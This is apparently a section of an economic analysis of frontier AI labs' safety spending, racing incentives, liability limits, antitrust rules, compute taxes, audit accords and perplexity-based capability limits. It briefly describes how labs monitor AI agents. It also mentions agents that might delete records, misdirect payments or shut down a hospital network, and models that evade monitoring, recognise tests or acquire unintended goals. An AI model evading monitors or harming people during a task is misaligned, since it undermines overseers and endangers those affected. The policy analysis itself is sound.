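The most detailed recent figure comes from Anthropic. In a sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety work, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. For research that AI itself carried out, the share was 12%. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* dates the sample to July 13 to 20.

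If the sample week was typical, the 6% share comes to about $1.5 billion of the roughly $26 billion a year that Anthropic spends on compute for training, research and internal use. That is 4% of all its compute spending and a little over 2% of its revenue. The $1.5 billion doesn't include salaries.

Investors have learned little more from the company's prospectus. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that the draft gave no figure for spending on safety research and described the returns as unclear. The draft also said that safety research competes with model development for limited compute, money and skilled researchers, which is the trade-off that the economic models assume.

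OpenAI's best-known safety figure dates from August, when it said that new safety monitoring added about 20% to its compute, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains that this is 20% on top of the cost of running the models that OpenAI monitors, not 20% of its chips, budget or researchers. Detectors that use little compute check a model's internal activity as it works and pass anything suspicious to AI agents for closer inspection. If OpenAI spent $1 billion on running the monitored models, the monitoring would cost another $200 million. Outsiders can't convert the 20% into a share of OpenAI's total spending without knowing how much of its work the company monitors.

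Staff numbers are even harder to compare. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute, but not how many employees work on safety. One of its oversight figures shows how little of this work people do themselves. According to Mint, an automated system flags about 100,000 records of agents' activity each week for further automated review, and passes about 50 of the most serious cases to humans.

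A laboratory can also change its safety figure greatly by changing what it counts as safety. Teaching a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to do something harmful, but also makes it more useful to customers. Anthropic counted work as capability research if it served both purposes equally, so its 6% is a conservative estimate. Suppose that another 20% of its research compute served both purposes. Counting all of it as safety would raise the share to 26%, and counting half would raise it to 16%. A laboratory with a broader definition could therefore report a higher share than Anthropic while doing less safety work.

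These figures don't include the cost of delays. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training this summer while it checked its models' behaviour. Anthropic said it saw no need to pause, but its October prospectus revealed that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). A few weeks of delay could cost a laboratory more than it spends on safety research in a year, if customers move to a rival's newer model in the meantime.

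None of this shows how much laboratories would spend on safety without a race. One week's figure from one company can't show a trend, and there is no similar laboratory without competitors to compare it with. Anthropic says it would expect its numbers to shift if laboratories coordinated to slow development, but doesn't say by how much or in which direction. According to Zvi, the company also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it didn't automate AI research. These statements suggest that competition affects its choices, but a series of spending figures would be much stronger evidence.

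### Can the race pay for more safety?

The race has increased the money available for safety, even if it lowers safety's share of spending. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025. If 4% of that went to safety, the same share as now, safety received about $290 million, a fifth of the current $1.5 billion. Even if the share was 8% in 2025, the amount has since more than doubled.

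Some of the money also makes safety researchers more productive. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) argues that an automated AI researcher can do safety research, and that more capable systems could help defend against dangerous ones. AI agents might run thousands of safety experiments that people wouldn't have time for, which could be very valuable. But the same agents can speed up capability research. If both kinds of research become ten times faster, people have a tenth of the time to react to each new model, and safety work that depends on human judgement or new laws may fall behind.

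Better safety methods can also encourage racing. In Gan's model, making each month of safety research 25% more productive would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if laboratories kept the same speed. They speed up in response, so the risk falls only to 66%. That is still three-quarters of the reduction, so the research is well worth doing.

Customers give laboratories another reason to spend on safety. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports that Dario Amodei has argued that businesses want models that are easy to control and understand. A bank would probably pay more for an agent that doesn't delete its records or send money to the wrong account. Anthropic's rapid growth is consistent with Amodei's argument, though customers may instead have liked how well its models wrote code.

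Customers are much less likely to pay for protection against a catastrophe that would affect everyone than for protection against everyday failures. Suppose one laboratory has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster and a slightly cheaper rival has a one-in-100 chance. A bank that switches to the safer laboratory pays more, but its purchase hardly changes which models other people use, so its chance of suffering a disaster stays almost the same. Work that prevents both everyday failures and catastrophes should therefore do well in a competitive market, but work that prevents only catastrophes may not.

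Regulation can fill part of this gap by requiring every laboratory to take the same precautions, so that a careful one doesn't lose customers to a careless one. This could explain why some executives ask for rules while spending heavily on the race. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago News that firms may support common constraints because they reduce the pressure to keep up by sacrificing safety. A laboratory may also spend more on safety if it expects that an accident would bring much stricter rules.

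### A loss that diversification can't spread

Owning shares in many companies doesn't protect an investor against a catastrophe that destroys them all. Suppose there are ten laboratories, each with a 1% chance of causing such a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%.

An investor has a 9.6% chance of losing everything whether they own one of the ten laboratories or all of them, because a catastrophe caused by any of the ten would ruin the investor.

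The risk of catastrophe is worse than the shared dependence on demand discussed earlier, because an investor could lose more than its stake, which venture investors assume can't happen. If demand for AI collapses, an investor with a tenth of its money in AI can lose only that tenth. A catastrophe could also wipe out its other shares, destroy its buildings and kill the people whose pensions it pays.

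In principle, investors with wide holdings should therefore worry more about catastrophe than a fund that owns only AI companies. Suppose a $10 billion investment in a laboratory raises the chance of a catastrophe by one in 10,000 and has an expected profit of $2 billion before counting that risk. For the whole world, the table uses the $146 trillion harm from an earlier example.

| Whose losses count | Loss in a catastrophe | Expected cost of the extra risk |
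|---|---|---|
| A fund that owns only this investment | $10 billion | $1 million |
| A pension fund with $500 billion | $500 billion | $50 million |
| An asset manager with $10 trillion | $10 trillion | $1 billion |
| The whole world | $146 trillion | $14.6 billion |

All three investors would expect to profit, although the expected harm to the world is more than seven times the profit. Each may also think that if it refused, somebody else would provide the money, so refusing would give up the profit without reducing the risk. Fund managers would suffer in a catastrophe like everyone else, so they may care more about the risk than these sums imply. But their clients hire them to earn returns, and the annual statements clients receive don't report small changes in the chance of a catastrophe.

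### Liability ends at bankruptcy

If a company had to pay for all the harm it caused, its owners would have to take that harm into account. Choi and colleagues work out how large the payment should be. Suppose a system earns its maker a profit of 1 if it is safe and brings customers a further benefit of C. If it is unsafe, it costs society D, of which the maker pays L. With a probability λ that it is unsafe, the maker releases it if

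(1 − λ) > λL,

while society gains from the release if

(1 − λ)(1 + C) > λD.

The two conditions are the same if L = D/(1 + C). The maker should pay for less than the full harm because it doesn't receive the full benefit. If customers gain as much as the maker does, the maker should pay for half the harm.

Limited liability prevents this from working for the largest harms. A company can't pay out more than it owns, and its shareholders don't usually have to cover the rest. Suppose a safe system would bring its maker $1 trillion and customers another $1 trillion, while an unsafe one would do $100 trillion of damage. The right payment for a disaster would be $50 trillion, and the maker would then release the system only if the chance of disaster were below 2%. If the maker has only $2 trillion to lose, it will release the system at any risk below 33%.

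Real laboratories could pay much less than that. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand when it filed its prospectus in October, according to Zvi. Its shares are worth far more, but they would lose most of their value after a disaster it caused, so victims couldn't collect what the shares are worth now. Insurance could cover some of the rest, but insurers have limited assets too. Nobody would be left to sue if the catastrophe killed everyone.

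Liability is much more useful for smaller disasters. Anthropic could afford to pay $20 billion in damages if one of its agents shut down a hospital network, so it would have a strong reason to prevent that. Some of the precautions, such as monitoring agents and limiting what they can access, would also lower the chance of a larger disaster.

Racing weakens even this incentive, because a laboratory that expects to fail if it falls behind has less to lose. Suppose a laboratory will be worth $100 billion if it keeps up with its rivals and nothing if it doesn't. Skipping a long safety test would raise its chance of keeping up from 50% to 60%, but would also create a 5% chance of a disaster that bankrupts it and does $1 trillion of damage. Shareholders would want to skip the test because their expected value would rise by $7 billion, from $50 billion to $57 billion (0.6 × 0.95 × $100 billion),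 even though the expected damage is $50 billion.

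## What could curb excess spending, and at what cost?

A laboratory that slows down alone may lose customers, so most proposals for curbing the race would change the rules for every company at once. But overspending has several causes, and a remedy for one may leave the others in place. Even if lenders knew about every circular deal, companies would still have a reason to build data centres to take each other's customers.

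| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Who must act | How companies could get round it | Less wasted capital? | Less risk of catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mergers | Business stealing | Companies and competition authorities | Investors fund new rivals | If spending is too high | Probably |
| Joint research | Duplicated work | Laboratories | Keep the best ideas private | Yes | Possibly |
| Shared or rented compute | Idle machines | Owners and tenants | Reserve capacity and hoard it | Yes | No |
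| Tax on compute | Business stealing | Legislators | Build abroad | If spending is too high | Unclear |
| Subsidy for safety | Harm to outsiders | Legislators | Relabel ordinary work | No | Probably |
| Limit on speed or capability | The rush to be first | All leading laboratories, or governments | Train in secret, or improve in ways nobody measures | Perhaps | Yes |
| Disclosure | Mistaken forecasts | Securities regulators | Use private companies | Yes | No |
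| Pressure from investors | Excessive optimism | Shareholders and lenders | Spend retained profits | Partly | Hardly |

### Fewer competitors

In the growing-prize example, merging four firms into two cuts total spending from 3.06 to 2.25. If firms receive 70% of the value they create, the best level for society is 2.04, so the merger removes most of the excess. If they receive 50%, the best level is 4, and the merger makes underinvestment worse.

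Mergers could also slow the race. In Gan's model, going from three laboratories to two cuts the share of compute used for capability research from 50% to 11% and the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53%.

When there are fewer firms, they can more easily act as a cartel and charge customers more. Suppose customers would use 100 units of computing if it were free, and one unit fewer for each dollar added to the price. Each unit costs $20 to supply. Four competing firms, each choosing its capacity separately, would supply 64 units in total at $36 each. If they instead formed a cartel to maximise their joint profit, they would supply 40 units at $60 each.

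| | Four competing firms | Cartel |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on supply | $1,280 | $800 |
| Firms' profit | $1,024 | $1,600 |
| Customers' gain beyond the price they pay | $2,048 | $800 |
| Total benefit minus cost | $3,072 | $2,400 |

The cartel cuts spending by more than a third, but the 24 units it doesn't supply would have been worth more to customers than they cost. The fall in capex alone therefore doesn't show that the cartel is an improvement.

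Laboratories could instead share their research and keep competing for customers. In Gan's model, if every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule, because nobody could get ahead by speeding up. Gan notes that real releases are delayed and partial, and that they also reach foreign rivals. Laboratories might also cut back on useful research if they couldn't keep the results to themselves for a while.

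A government could also run a cautious laboratory of its own. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a public project that puts safety before speed can encourage private firms to be more careful (UChicago Harris, 2026). The public laboratory would be one more to pay for, so its benefit would have to come from safety.

### What competition law allows

The Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between competitors, bans unreasonable restraints of trade. Courts condemn price fixing and bare agreements to restrict output regardless of any benefit. For most other collaborations, they weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that an agreement to slow AI development could count as a restriction of output. Companies that jointly fund safety research but set their own timetables face much less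 legal risk.

An agreement between competitors may violate antitrust law even if its motive is safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that letting engineers compete on price would endanger the public.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked in September for a "narrow waiver" that would let rivals discuss some kinds of safety coordination. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, answered that companies were seeking "barriers to entry" and that everyone should be suspicious, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI's top lobbyist said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for weeks and didn't need a waiver to talk about it.

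Most competition experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption but thought official guidance would help. The Department of Justice can already review a proposed collaboration and say whether it would object. A 2014 government statement also offers antitrust reassurance to companies that share technical details of cyberattacks, but Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cautions that the statement may not cover agreements about release dates or the pace of development.

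AI labs can probably share safety tests under current law, but they would take a serious legal risk by agreeing on how many chips to buy. Congress could remove that risk by setting a limit on purchases itself, because the companies would then be obeying a law instead of making a deal with their rivals.

### Sharing machines

Shared compute reduces the waste that comes from not knowing which company will need it. In the earlier newsvendor example, a company facing demand of anywhere from 50 to 150 machines builds 125. Together, two such companies build 250 machines and have an expected loss of $75.

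If the two companies share machines and their demands are independent, they need only about 229 machines, and the expected loss falls to $53. If one company's extra customers always come from the other, 200 machines are exactly enough and the loss disappears. But if demand for both companies rises and falls together, sharing saves nothing.

Renting from a cloud company already provides much of this benefit when customers switch between laboratories. Cheap rental also makes it easier to start a laboratory, which gives customers more choice but adds competitors to the race.

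### Taxing compute or subsidising safety

A tax makes companies pay more for each machine, so they buy fewer. In the growing-prize example, a tax at rate t cuts the four firms' total spending to

X = (1.75/(1 + t))².

The tax rate on compute that brings spending to the best level for society is 1.75k − 1, where k is the share of value that firms receive. If k is 70%, the right tax is 22.5%. If k is 50%, the rate is −12.5%, so the government should subsidise compute instead. The government would need to estimate k before it could choose between a tax and a subsidy.

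Companies could avoid the tax by building abroad. A tax on only the largest training runs would miss much development. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026.

Taxing compute also makes safety research more expensive. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled competitors that divide their spending between performance and safety. When the competitors were alike, more expensive compute made disaster less likely only if extra spending improved performance faster than it improved safety. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, extra resources make the race safer when there are few firms, so a tax could make it more dangerous in that case.

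Jensen and colleagues found that a large enough subsidy could make a disaster as unlikely as the government wanted. But subsidising a company that was only somewhat more worried about safety than its rivals often made matters worse. A subsidy restricted to safety work would be better targeted, though companies would have a reason to relabel ordinary work as safety work. Anthropic has had difficulty classifying research that serves both purposes, which suggests how hard relabelling would be to police. The subsidy would also add to spending, so only the benefit to outsiders can justify it.

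### Audits without a speed limit

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers of control. Under the accord, companies should monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent auditor, and have an independent committee of directors oversee the whole system.

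According to Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, the accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". It sets no penalties and does not limit how fast companies develop AI. Gan argues that it therefore does not end the race, because a laboratory that passes every audit still gains by being first. Audits could still make development safer, although laboratories in his model offset part of that benefit by speeding up.

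His model doesn't cover how well the audits would work. A board that received a bad report might delay an AI model, which would slow that laboratory even without a rule about speed.

Governments are unlikely to impose a rule as slow as Gan's 69-month one, but he also considers a rule that adds at most 12 months. Under that rule, laboratories spend 7.7% of their compute on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 47%. Amodei wrote in September that a similar delay, an extra year or two, could greatly reduce the risk, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

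A speed limit might save little capital at first. In Gan's model, total compute keeps growing under the limit, and laboratories use more of it to serve customers. Real laboratories would probably order fewer chips, since Anthropic uses about two-thirds of its compute for training, research and internal work. But they would still owe rent on capacity they had already reserved.

Companies have also slowed down voluntarily. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks and moved dozens of engineers to safety and security. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original date or the new one. Earlier in November, the evaluator METR had found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before,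 according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Voluntary restraint may also depend on what rivals do. According to Rodriguez's *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, OpenAI's safety framework lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Amodei now wants a law requiring every leading lab to wait 60–90 days before using a new frontier model to build the next one. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait.

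### How to measure a limit

On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were good enough. They wrote that shared standards would keep careful companies from being at "a competitive disadvantage" (quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*).

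Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity as a yardstick in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of text, and lower is better. On OpenAI's own computer code, log-perplexity has fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that solved open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability the model gave the correct next fragment rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at about 50%. He wants laboratories to stop at an agreed limit until they can better understand and monitor AI.

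In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own figures on December 4. But he pointed out that perplexity measures only the first stage of training and misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model improves by receiving rewards for good results. Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models, reported by IT之家, shows how much this omission can matter.

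| Model | Log-perplexity | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Pachocki had acknowledged this weakness himself. Kaplan also warned that companies could make their perplexity look worse without weakening their models, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). And a limit on the first stage of training would encourage companies to spend more on reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models with unintended goals. Companies would then keep racing, using the same chips for a different kind of training.

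Kaplan would also track what finished models can do, how well they evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. Those measures assess the danger more directly, but they rely on tests that go out of date and that a model may recognise. OpenAI's plan also leaves open what improvement in monitoring would be enough and who would verify it, as IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* notes.

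### Better information, or leaving it to investors

Disclosure helps when overspending comes from mistakes. In the growing-prize example, accurate information about rivals' plans would cut total spending from 4.14 to 3.06, although the firms would still race.

Securities regulators could require companies to publish when their leases start, whose debts they guarantee and how much of their revenue comes from customers they have financed. Lenders could then charge more for riskier projects. But publishing detailed plans can help rivals coordinate as well as avoid mistakes, and a small company may reveal a promising site to a richer competitor.

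Investors can also restrain spending without a new rule, by demanding a higher return. If they want 18% instead of 15%, the user cost of equipment rises from 40% to 43% of its value. That works like a 7.5% tax and cuts spending in the example from 3.06 to 2.65. Investors' demands have less effect on companies that can pay from their own profits, or on a founder whom shareholders can't outvote.

Opponents of intervention think governments should go no further. Owners and lenders bear most of the losses from an unprofitable data centre, so they have good reason to stop building. New rules could also protect established companies. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to a small group of companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

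The growing-prize example partly supports this position. If firms receive 70% of the value they create, the 22.5% tax would save society only about 5% of the potential net benefit. But if the share were 50%, the same tax would raise society's loss from 2% to 8%. When nobody knows the share, doing nothing may well be less harmful than imposing the tax.

The argument is much weaker for catastrophes, because investors would bear only a small part of the harm. It also fails if investors expect a government rescue after a crash, because they would then keep the profits of a boom but pass on some of the losses.

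### Governments that want to win

Governments can also make the race more expensive. American companies can deduct the full cost of new equipment from their taxable profits in the year they buy it, and many states exempt data centres from sales tax. If subsidies covered a fifth of every firm's costs in the growing-prize example, total spending would rise from 3.06 to 4.79, more than the 4.38 of revenue it would bring in. The firms would still profit because taxpayers would pay part of the cost.

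National rivalry makes such support harder to withdraw. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and Xi Jinping called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook". Amodei himself says a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States, and he supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

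If firms in one country agree to spend less, foreign rivals can offset much of the cut by spending more. Suppose two of the four firms in the example are American and two are Chinese, and the American firms agree to halve their spending. The Chinese firms then expand to win the American firms' customers, which cancels about half of the cut, and total spending falls only from 3.06 to 2.70.

A government may still have good reasons to spend more than companies would. AI that finds weaknesses in a country's power grid before an attacker does could be worth far more than its revenue. But if a government mainly wants to stay ahead of another country, each country's spending reduces the benefit of the other's, as it does between companies.

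Altman said in September that OpenAI would most clearly need government support for international coordination, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. Each country would want to verify that the other was keeping to an agreement. A large data centre is hard to hide because it uses so much electricity, but inspectors would need much closer access to tell whether its chips were running models for customers or training the next one.
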